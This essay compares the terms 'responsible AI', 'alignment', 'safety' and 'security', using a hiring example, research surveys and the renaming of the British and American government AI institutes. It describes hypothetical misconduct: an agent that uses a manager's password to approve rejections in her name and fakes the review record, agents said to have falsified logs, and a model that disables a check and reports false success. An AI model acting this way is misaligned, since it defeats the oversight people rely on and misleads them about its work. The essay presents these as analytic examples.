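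AI companies also write rules for themselves. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) examines the safety frameworks in which leading developers specify the dangers that would make them add safeguards or hold a model back. Those dangers are mainly weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control. Most of the frameworks have no trigger for discrimination, but NVIDIA's includes "unlawful discrimination at scale", which leads to a mandatory review by an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's covers harm from ordinary, well-meant use, including discriminatory results. The woman with the gap in her CV could appeal to those two frameworks, but not to most of the others.

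### What gets counted

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), has a chapter on responsible AI that divides the subject into 14 dimensions. Most resemble the OECD's and NIST's principles, and others include AI's environmental impact, the truthfulness of its answers and people's ability to appeal against a decision. None concerns what a system is itself trying to do. The dimension called "autonomy and human agency" is about the autonomy of people, whom an AI system shouldn't manipulate or coerce.

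The chapter tracks progress with figures like these:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the AI Incident Database | 233 | 362 |
| Surveyed organisations with no responsible AI policies | 24% | 11% |
| Average maturity of those organisations' practices, out of 4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Responsible AI papers at six conferences | 1,278 | 1,521 |
| Developers' average score for transparency, out of 100 | 58 | 40 |

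The incidents are very mixed. In one of the chapter's examples, xAI made a bad decision about its own product when it relaxed the filters on its chatbot Grok, which then praised Hitler. In another, the AI tool worked well, but fraudsters used it to fake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong and convince fans that they were in a relationship with him. The count could also have risen partly because AI is more widely used and journalists watch it more closely.

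Of the 1,521 papers accepted in 2025, 641 were about security and safety, more than were about fairness (462), transparency (405) or privacy (248), though some papers belong to several groups. Stanford therefore counts AI safety as part of responsible AI, a classification many people in AI safety would not expect.

"Responsible AI" is a broad term and, like "alignment", it covers goals that can conflict. Stanford HAI describes an experiment by Kemmerzell and Schreiner, who trained programs to analyse faces and tried to improve one quality at a time. They added noise during training so that nobody could identify individuals in the data, a technique called differential privacy. This improved privacy but made the programs less fair and less explainable, and in some configurations accuracy fell by as much as 33 percentage points. No method improved all the qualities they measured. Wasif and colleagues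 found a similar conflict when hospitals jointly trained a program to detect Alzheimer's disease. Stronger privacy protection made the program less accurate, and the hospitals with the least data were affected most.

The supermarket would soon face this conflict. It needs to know which applicants are disabled to check whether the program treats them fairly, but a strict privacy policy might forbid it to ask. Stanford HAI finds no shared framework for making such choices. Customers therefore learn about as much from a company's claim that it practises responsible AI as from a claim that its model is aligned.

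### The rejected applicant

The term "responsible AI" is more useful when someone turns it into questions about a particular decision. For the woman the program ranked low, the important questions are who is accountable, what they tested and what she can do about her ranking.

Accountability is hard to assign because the supermarket can say it relied on the vendor's expertise, and the vendor can say the prejudice was in the supermarket's own records. Stanford HAI notes that people still dispute whether the developer or the buyer of a system should answer for it. Under its definition of accountability, the two companies would at least have to settle this in advance by naming a person who owns the system, deciding who can approve a new version, and arranging how to investigate complaints and compensate people.

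The first test compares how often the program shortlists men and women. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the program shortlists 200 of the men but only 120 of the women, women succeed 60% as often as men. Under a long-standing American rule of thumb, anything below 80% is a warning sign. But equal rates wouldn't prove that the program is fair, because it might still pick the wrong women. The supermarket also needs to know how often the program rejects people who would have been good at the job, and whether this happens more to women. Since nobody sees how rejected applicants would have performed, the supermarket would have to interview a random sample of them, ideally with interviewers who don't know the program's scores.

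Stanford HAI's example of good practice, an employer with a screening tool, illustrates the remedy. A person reviews every rejection, and the employer tells candidates that it uses AI and explains the main factors behind a decision. Candidates can ask a human to reconsider and correct mistakes. In the EU, data protection law already gives people some rights to contest important decisions that companies fully automate.

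These requirements are good, but a company can meet them badly. The program in this example rejects 1,680 people. A manager who spends one minute on each will need 28 hours, and after the first hour will probably approve nearly every rejection. The explanation "employment history" won't help the woman much, whereas "you lost points for the gap from 2021 to 2023" would let her explain what she was doing. And if the supermarket takes two months to reconsider, somebody else will have the job.

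Even so, this checklist describes the problem much better than Christiano's definition of alignment does. The harm comes from old decisions, a careless purchase and the lack of an appeal, all of which people can fix. The ranking program has no hidden aims and isn't disobeying anybody.

### An agent that exceeds its authority

Now suppose the supermarket replaces the program with an AI agent that reads applications, writes to candidates and arranges interviews. It has to fill 40 posts by Friday, and a manager must approve every rejection. On Wednesday the manager is ill. The agent finds her saved password, approves 900 rejections in her name and records that she reviewed them.

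| Question | Ranking program | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who is accountable? | The supermarket and the vendor | The same two, including whoever left the password within reach |
| What should they test? | Shortlisting rates and mistakes for each group | Also whether the agent uses access that nobody meant to give it |
| What can an applicant do? | Ask for reasons and a human decision | The same, if anyone discovers that no human decided |
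| Why did it happen? | The program copied old decisions | No answer from the checklist |
| Would it happen under observation? | Yes, the same CV gets the same score | No answer from the checklist |

The unanswered questions affect what the supermarket should do next. If the agent took the saved password as permission, clearer instructions might be enough. If it realized the manager wouldn't approve and went ahead anyway, clearer instructions might only teach it to be more careful about what it leaves in the record. Alignment researchers try to tell these cases apart, and none of the 14 dimensions would help them.

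A more serious problem is that the hiring checklist relies on accurate records. Human review, explanations and appeals all depend on someone seeing what happened. A ranking program can be unfair, but it can't forge the signature of the person who is supposed to catch the unfairness. This agent, however, has changed the record, and some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face also faked records of their own actions.

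People who work on responsible AI already have some precautions for this problem. Stanford HAI gives the example of an industrial control system that returns to manual control when its readings become too unusual. The supermarket could keep its logs where the agent can't edit them, and suspend the agent if rejections suddenly jump. These precautions don't require a theory about the agent's motives, but they are weakest against an agent that has learned the limit and stays just below it.

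Businesses have begun to notice the risk of autonomous or unintended actions by AI systems. In the survey behind the chapter, which Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey, 44% of organisations considered this risk relevant, and 29% said they were actively reducing it. The survey's 2024 edition didn't include it. Only 30% considered equity and fairness relevant, so corporate responsible AI is not preoccupied with bias.

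The checklist also covers the supermarket's decisions, which a study of the agent's motives would miss. A researcher might explain exactly why the agent used the password without asking why the supermarket let software reject 900 people in a day while its only supervisor was at home in bed.

### Two groups of researchers

The people who study these two kinds of failure seldom write papers together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) looked at who had co-written papers with whom instead of counting citations, because a joint paper shows that people worked together.

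They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They selected those with keywords typical of AI safety or AI ethics, then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. A paper counted as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, and as pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords. Fewer than 10% matched both. They then drew a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers.

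In that network, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. That is a strong preference, since random pairing would give about 50% with two groups of similar size. But 51% of the regular authors had keywords from both fields in their papers. Roytburg and Miller's three percentages (83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics) fit together exactly if the calculation had only two groups, so it seems to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one field. Those authors may not be true hybrids, since a single keyword was enough to count someone as mixed. Still, the 83.1% alone doesn't show this overlap in vocabulary.

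Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the two fields. Of the shortest co-author chains from safety researchers to ethics researchers, 58.0% pass through the best-connected 1% of authors. However, when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this dependence on a few people therefore arises because some researchers have far more co-authors than others, which is true in many sciences. The clearer sign of a divide is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% after the shuffling.

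Co-authorship can't show whether the two groups read each other's work or disagree, since researchers may argue often without ever writing a paper together. Citations would show more about who reads whom, but people also cite work to attack it. Neither count can show that research on fairness gets in the way of research on takeover, or why the groups are separate. They might disagree about what matters, or just work in different departments and apply for different grants.

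Silva's study of what the papers contain fills part of this gap. A language model sorted 69,290 papers from ten conferences, also from 2020 to 2025, by their titles and abstracts. It found 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics. Safety grew from 0.5% of all papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it narrowly overtook ethics. The two groups rely on different evidence:

| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
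|---|---|---|
| mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| use automated measurements | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| study people directly | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Part of the difference follows from the definitions, because Silva normally counted social bias in language models as ethics. Silva therefore also checked the wording of papers in both groups. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm as a matter of safety. The others included papers that treated failures of safety measures as ethics. These papers showed that filters for toxic language, and in one case alignment training itself, worked against people from racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English.

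Silva links the neglect of race to the safety movement's intellectual roots, which Gebru and Torres trace to eugenics. The counts show the neglect but don't show whether that explanation is right. They also give little support to the idea that safety researchers are obsessed with catastrophe. Only 28 of the safety papers (1.3%) were about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or controlling a system that might misbehave. Many more were about interpretability or bypassing a model's safeguards. However, researchers do publish a good deal on catastrophe outside these conferences, on forums and in company reports.

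### How broad is "AI safety"?

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) think the divide rests partly on too narrow an idea of safety. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, they reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and sorted them by type of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as a blurred road sign that a program misreads. Many others were about systems that nobody can monitor properly, or about attacks with deliberately misleading inputs. The smallest of the eight groups, "undesirable behaviour", contained the work on corrigibility and the papers about existential risk.

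"AI Safety for Everyone" concludes that AI safety continues the older engineering tradition that made aircraft and medicines safer. It warns that equating the field with existential risk could drive away researchers with other interests, mislead the public, and give anyone who doubts the predictions of extinction a reason to resist safety measures altogether. The paper does not argue that researchers should stop studying existential risk.

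The review shows that a lot of work on making AI safe has nothing to do with extinction. It is weaker evidence about what people mean by "AI safety", because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for variants of "safe", "robust" or "align", and a search for "robust" will find many papers on robustness to noise. They also left out the forums and most unreviewed papers, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place, and they stopped searching in November 2023.

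Silva made the opposite choice and put ordinary robustness in a separate category, so a paper on blurred road signs counts as AI safety in one study but not in the other. Both choices are defensible, and both studies explain them. But "safety" or "responsible AI" may not be clearer than "alignment", since researchers have to decide what the term means before they can count the papers.

### Does anyone have to comply?

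The most common complaint about responsible AI is that companies can endorse it without committing to anything. Digital Policy Alert points out that the OECD's principles are non-binding so that each government can adapt them to its own laws. Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company publishes principles to improve its reputation but doesn't change its practices.

The figures in the AI Index are compatible with this. More organisations have policies, but the companies that build the largest models have become less open about those models. Of the seven leading models that Stanford HAI compared, only Claude Opus 4.5 had published results for more than two of the nine safety and responsible AI benchmarks, although nearly all the developers reported capability results. In the survey, 36% of organisations said their responsible AI policies had improved business operations, and 25% said the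 policies had reduced incidents.

None of this proves bad faith. Most organisations in the survey don't build the models, and Stanford HAI says developers run internal tests that they don't publish in comparable form. A policy can also both please customers and protect applicants. Dai made the same accusation against alignment research, calling it product development in disguise, so the accusation gives no reason to prefer one term to the other.

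A better answer to the complaint is that some of the duties are law. The woman's right not to suffer discrimination doesn't depend on what the field is called, and an employer who discriminates can't escape liability by blaming a program. In the survey, 60% of organisations said the EU's data protection law had influenced their practices, 43% named its AI Act, and only 12% said no regulation had. The AI Act's requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems doesn't yet apply, because the Act is taking effect in stages. The name "responsible AI" gives no protection by itself, as the US government showed in 2025 when it removed the term from some of its research agreements.

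The other complaints concern priorities. Some people in AI ethics say that fear of extinction takes money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument, and contrast it with engineers' complaint that demands for justice are often too vague to build into a model. The engineers have a point, because "treat applicants fairly" leaves open whether to equalise shortlisting rates or error rates. But this doesn't make fairness a bad aim, since people still accept "don't seize power" as an aim, and it is no easier to build into a model.

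People who favour responsible AI can also argue that their evidence is better. Silva cites studies showing that face-analysis programs made more mistakes on some groups than on others, and that a health algorithm already in use referred too few Black patients for care, whereas nobody has observed an AI takeover. This argument was stronger before 2026, because investigators have since documented agents breaking into other companies' computers against instructions. Those cases mean that a system acting against its operator is no longer a purely speculative harm, though they don't show that a takeover is coming.

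"Responsible AI" covers only some of the problems such a system raises. After a break-in by AI agents, a court could decide which company should pay, and a regulator could order better logs and tighter access controls, without either learning why the agents did it. The developer would still need to know why before training its next model, and most of the people who could find out call their work "alignment".

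## What happened when governments changed their vocabulary?

In 2025 Britain and the United States both removed the word "safety" from the names of their government AI institutes. These renamings are the closest thing to a test of whether changing a term changes the work, because both institutes described their tasks under the old name and again under the new one. However, neither government was replacing the word "alignment" or trying to settle an argument among researchers.

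The effect of a new name is hard to isolate because governments often bring in new ministers, managers or orders at the same time, and any of these could change the work on its own.

### Britain drops "safety"

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month in which it hosted the first AI Safety Summit. In its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers gave the institute four subjects to start with:

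- whether AI could help people hack computers, acquire weapons or spread disinformation
- harm to society, including manipulation, loss of privacy, biased answers and "systemic discrimination"
- how well the safeguards on AI systems work
- "loss of control", for example through a system that deceives its operators or copies itself

The paper included "AI safety and security" in the institute's scope from the beginning. Despite its name, the institute did not plan to declare any AI system safe.

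On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He attributed the change, in the UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, to the institute's focus on risks such as chemical weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The press release added that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", but Kyle also promised in it that the institute's work "won't change".

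Those two statements are consistent only if the institute hadn't been working on bias in the first place. Kyle said roughly that ten days later in a written statement to Parliament, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), where he wrote that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". This is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which put biased answers and discrimination among the first things the institute would test for. The journalist David Meyer (2025) was probably closer to the truth when he wrote in Fortune that the institute had been mainly about weapons and loss of control, with a "partial focus" on problems like bias and misinformation.

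Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that other parts of his department would still deal with bias, for instance through a competition for ways to reduce discrimination. But the institute is the part of government that can test leading models before companies release them, so officials elsewhere may have had to study bias without that access.

Critics worried about this straight away. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported objections from several, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, discussed the wording in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). It explained that English speakers use "safety" for things that might be faulty, like aircraft, and "security" when they fear an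 attack, as at an airport. (Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both.) The group feared a "dangerous narrowing of focus".

By that distinction, a chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a medicine is a safety problem, and a spy who steals the chatbot is a security problem. A model that deceives its own developer doesn't clearly fit either category, because the adversary is also the faulty product. So the new name didn't obviously exclude the danger most of the people who coined "alignment" were thinking about.

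### What the institute did next

The UK AI Security Institute published *Our Research Agenda* in May 2025, three months after the change. The table compares it with the founding paper.

| Subject | Plan of November 2023 | Agenda of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and hacking | One of four priorities | Two of six risk areas |
| Other crime | Hardly mentioned | A risk area of its own |
| Bias and discrimination | Part of a priority | Not among the risk areas |
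| Manipulation of people | Part of the same priority | A risk area of its own |
| Loss of control | One of four priorities | A risk area, and separate research on control and alignment |
| Effects of widespread use | Part of a priority | A risk area, described as new for 2025 |

The critics were right about bias. Otherwise, the agenda is broader than the plan, and parts of it have little to do with security in the ordinary sense. Under "societal resilience", the institute wanted to study people who rely too heavily on AI, job market changes that threaten the economy, and unreliable answers that damage people's health. Under "human influence", it was running laboratory studies of the emotional bonds people form with chatbots. It had also built 50 tests of whether a model could copy itself across the internet, a risk that belongs to the old category of loss of control.

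However, the institute had barely started when the plan was written, and it had hired more than 100 technical staff by the time of the later agenda. An institute growing that fast would probably have taken on new subjects under any name. The agenda also leaves out work that the institute considers too sensitive to publish, so the rows on weapons and hacking may understate its work in those areas.

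Funding and leadership also make it hard to isolate the effect of the new name. The UK AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million a year, but without a comparable figure from before the renaming, this can't show whether the new name brought more money. Ian Hogarth chaired the institute before and after the change. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, where he had been chief AI officer. A director with that background might move the work towards national security more than any name would, or the government might have chosen him for the same reason it chose the name.

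Then, in July 2026, a reorganisation moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, ministers also divided the functions of Kyle's old department among several others. Kyle had told Parliament that his department would look after bias, but the government's fact sheet on the changes didn't mention who would do so now. The institute kept its name. Its current official page, the UK government's *AI Security Institute*, gives its mission as providing governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", which would suit both its old name and its current one.

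### An alignment fund at a security institute

Less than six months after dropping "safety" from its name, the UK AI Security Institute launched a fund with "alignment", an older and more disputed term, in its title. *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) announced over £15 million for research. By February 2026, the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the first grants had gone to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

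Kyle, who had renamed the institute, said that alignment had been at the heart of its work "since day one", according to Government Transformation's *UK leads global push on safe AI with £15m Alignment Project*. The founding paper had named loss of control as a priority for the institute, rather than alignment, but the two subjects overlap a good deal.

The institute also had a grant fund with a title closer to its new name. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* offered up to £200,000 per grant to protect critical industries, prevent misuse and keep capable systems under human oversight. Despite the new name, the institute's larger grants were still for alignment, and a researcher could get up to £1 million from the Alignment Project.

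Officials used the word "alignment" in different senses. In the February 2026 press release, it means getting AI systems to "reliably act as we intend them to", which is close to task reliability, and the promised benefits include shorter medical scans. On the LessWrong forum, the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team described its subject as AI systems that people can't control and that pursue a course of action which could cause "egregious harm". That is much closer to takeover avoidance. Both descriptions might help to raise money, but the alignment team would probably have been disappointed by a research proposal to make medical scans more accurate.

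The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* described the fund's aims to applicants more exactly. The fund was for research on how to prevent AI systems from doing things that threaten "our collective security" even if they try to, and on how to design systems that don't try. The phrase "collective security" fits the institute's new name, but Soares and colleagues drew the same distinction in 2014.

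The government had said that a second round of grants would open in summer 2026. By August, the UK AI Security Institute said on its website *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason, and its recent move to another department may or may not have been related. Both the institute and the fund kept their names when the plans changed.

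### From "safety" to "innovation" in Washington

The US AI Safety Institute was part of the standards agency NIST, which described the institute's job as developing tests and guidelines that would "help accelerate safe AI innovation" (NIST, 2024). On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Donald Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

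Lutnick was more combative than Kyle. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He then gave the new centre plenty of national security work. CAISI would:

- reach voluntary agreements with AI companies and test their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons"
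- compare American AI systems with those of rival countries
- look for back doors and other "covert, malicious behavior" in the systems of adversaries
- resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments

The word "demonstrable" could matter because a tester can demonstrate that a model gives useful instructions for making a nerve agent, but it's much harder to demonstrate that a model has a hidden aim. The list also mentions covert behaviour only in connection with adversaries' systems, so someone who followed it literally would search a foreign model for a concealed back door but might not search an American one for a concealed goal. The list is not exhaustive, though, and the U.S. Department of Commerce also wanted CAISI to find threats in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad".

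Much else stayed the same, including CAISI's place inside NIST. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie's notice from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, included a comment welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed with the old institute in August 2024 remained in force, although CAISI renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities.

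In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which allowed CAISI to evaluate their models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that the news came a day after reports that the administration was considering more oversight, possibly including government clearance of new models. Less than a year after Lutnick's attack on regulation, the renamed centre had agreements with more companies than the old institute had in August 2024.

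CAISI also had a new director, Chris Fall, whom the government technology publication MeriTalk described as "newly appointed" when he announced the agreements. He may have pushed for them, or the government may have been reacting to more dangerous models. The words "standards and innovation" probably didn't lead to the agreements.

### The agreement changed before the names

The American changes had begun before Lutnick's announcement. In March 2025 Will Knight reported in Wired that NIST had sent a revised research agreement to members of the institute's consortium. NIST had originally opened the consortium, a group of outside organisations that helped with the institute's work, to anyone "interested in AI safety". According to Knight, the new agreement removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST expected members to contribute, and asked members to give priority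 to reducing "ideological bias". It also dropped some work on tracing where online content comes from and labelling what AI has made.

Knight's report supports the claim that NIST changed the terms on which outside researchers could cooperate with one institute, which is narrower than the ban on the three phrases that people sometimes describe. Those researchers could still study fairness in their own time or with other money. But the wording of an agreement is more likely to affect work than an institute's name is. It tells members what NIST will accept as a contribution, and a university deciding how to assign two of its staff for a year may well choose another topic. Knight's report doesn't establish how many projects stopped.

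The order of events is informative:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | NIST reportedly removes the three phrases from the consortium's agreement |
| June 2025 | The institute loses "safety" from its name |
| May 2026 | The consortium loses "safety" from its name |

So the consortium had "safety" in its title for more than a year although, if Knight's account is right, it did not list safety among the skills it asked for. When NIST changed the title, it said the new one would "reflect the group's newly expanded goals", including innovation and AI adoption (The National, 2026). ANSI's notice, *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026), also lists promoting American AI technology. NIST required existing members to sign an amendment accepting the changes (NIST, 2026).

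As the word "safety" disappeared, NIST restarted a group on chemical and biological security from the old consortium. This work had begun under the "safety" label.

### Summits and "super intelligence"

The titles of the international AI summits seem to show governments losing interest in danger. Britain held the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, France held the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. (A smaller meeting in Seoul in 2024 had none of these words in its title.)

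But each summit had a different host, and hosts choose titles that suit their own interests. The titles also reveal little about what guests did there. Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in the same week that it renamed its institute, partly because it thought the text didn't deal properly with national security. A year later, it announced its first alignment grants at the Impact Summit. The scientific report on AI risks commissioned at the 2023 summit became the International AI Safety Report, keeping "safety" in its title. In the letter explaining why he had dropped the word, Kyle cited the report's 2025 edition to warn that risks might come "from the models themselves".

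The White House has since moved to a more dramatic term, "super intelligence". In late September 2026, after Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries. Reuters reported that China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which the Associated Press described as the companies' promise to police themselves. On 4 October, according to Gizmodo, Trump chose the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

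An official who says "super intelligence" appears to take the possibility of extremely powerful AI more seriously than one who says "innovation". The accord itself covers companies' internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and nobody can enforce it in court. Despite the accord's title, the auditor will have to examine the models companies have now. Trump also promised, within days of adopting the term, never to "stifle" AI.

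It is too early to look for changes in anyone's work. The talks with China may eventually be a small test, because Washington calls them a dialogue about superintelligence and Beijing a dialogue about AI. If the delegates discuss hacking by AI agents, that discussion will have had both names.

### When the word is in a law

Legal terms need to be more precise than those in a minister's speech, because people may have to show that they comply with the law. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" in recital 110, which lists dangers from the most powerful general-purpose models. Recitals introduce the Act and help courts interpret it, but they don't impose duties by themselves. The binding articles require the makers of those models to assess and reduce "systemic risks".

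The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It treats loss of control as one of four risks that they must always consider. It defines this as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and gives "misalignment with human intent or values" as one possible source. A separate list of harmful tendencies includes misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values as two items, alongside made-up answers, discriminatory bias and unreliable performance.

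The code lists unreliable performance and discriminatory bias separately from "misalignment", which would be unnecessary if the word covered everything a model does badly or every social harm. The code therefore appears to use "misalignment" in a sense narrower than either task reliability or social judiciousness, and closer to what worries people who fear a takeover. But "human intent" leaves open whether the developer's or the user's intent counts.

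A hypothetical auditor gives a model 1,000 programming tasks. The model fails 40 because its code is wrong. In two more, it detects that it can't do what the instructions require, disables the check that would have revealed this, and reports success. The developer then trains a better version, and the auditor repeats the test.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistakes | 40 | 10 |
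| Concealed failures | 2 | 4 |
| All failures | 42 | 14 |

Misalignment has fallen by two thirds if it means any failure to do what the developer wanted, but it has doubled if it means knowingly acting against the developer's wishes. Two extra cases could easily be chance, so a sensible auditor would run many more tasks before reporting a doubling. The company could put the first result in its report to the regulator without making a false statement. An auditor worried about takeover would want different evidence, such as whether the model also conceals things when nobody has set it an impossible task. An auditor concerned with social effects couldn't learn from any of these numbers who uses the software or whom it harms.

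Jha and colleagues quote other definitions of alignment that would have the auditor check different things. One refers to the goals and values that a system's designers have in mind, and another to the "social norms and values" of the community that uses it. Under the second, the auditor couldn't begin until somebody had decided who belonged to the community.

A regulator can avoid most of this by stating in the requirement what to measure. "Report how often the model conceals a failure from the person who set the task" is longer than "assess misalignment", but two auditors following it would at least count the same things.

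### Is "security" any clearer?

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) gives some reason to doubt that "security" has a settled meaning, so governments may not have replaced a vague word with a precise one. It sets out an agenda for the whole field of AI security, based on structured interviews with leaders in industry, government and civil society and on a workshop of experts. More than 20 people contributed. It ranks possible projects twice, once by importance and once by cost-effectiveness.

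A national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging American AI scored highest for importance, followed by sharing information about incidents and then rules for what AI agents may do. An online collection of trusted guidance scored highest for cost-effectiveness, followed by specifications for "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

Three of the researchers, including one of the two senior authors, work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming to AI laboratories and governments. Irregular's staff also helped to design the interviews and the workshop. Gekker and colleagues disclose this prominently, and RAND, the research organisation that employs other members of the team, asked independent reviewers to check whether these interests had influenced the recommendations. The scores are still the opinions of about two dozen people,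 and a different group might have produced a different order.

Gekker and colleagues include shared terminology among the foundations the field needs, because people in different parts of it have to communicate. But it isn't among the ten most important projects or the six most cost-effective. These experts evidently thought agreeing on words was worth doing, but less urgent than preventing theft.

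The agenda's own use of "security" shows why the work might be needed. Much of the agenda is about protecting the AI, meaning its code, its data and the numbers inside the model that a thief would want to copy. Britain's AI Security Institute mainly aims to protect the public. The agenda also covers cases in which an AI agent attacks the computers it runs on, and methods for preventing "unaligned AI actions". So "AI security" can mean protecting a model from spies, protecting people from criminals who use a model, or protecting everyone from the model. A minister who announces more money for it could have any of these in mind, and they can require different measures, since securing a building against thieves does not stop the model inside from misbehaving.

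### Did the new names cause anything?

In both countries, a new government chose the new name. Labour had taken office seven months before the British change, and Trump less than five months before the American one. Each government had its own ideas about AI, which could have produced both the name and the changes in the work. If Knight's report is accurate, NIST changed what it asked of researchers in the consortium's agreement before it changed either name, so the new names can't have caused that change.

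The cases count against the stronger claims that dropping a word ends the work associated with it and that keeping a word protects that work. After dropping "safety" from their names, the British institute expanded its research on alignment and loss of control, and the American one tested models from more companies. The postponement of the second round of alignment grants makes it hard to believe that keeping a word protects the work. Canada and Australia offer a rough comparison, because their institutes still have "safety" in their names and both countries support the same Alignment Project as Britain's renamed institute.

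None of this can rule out slower effects. An institute with "security" in its name may attract more applicants from the intelligence services and fewer sociologists, and after ten years the difference in staff could be large. A junior researcher may decide not to propose a study of discrimination because it doesn't seem to fit the institute's name. Finding out would require comparing job advertisements, applications and completed tests in Britain with those in Canada over the same years. Even then, it would be hard to isolate the effect of the name, because the two countries differ in many other ways.

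The clearest loss was the British institute's work on bias, which Kyle ended with a sentence in a press release. He could have given the same order to an AI Safety Institute, but he might have found it harder to defend, because people expect a safety institute to care if a product treats some users unfairly. The new name let him argue that bias had never really been the institute's business.
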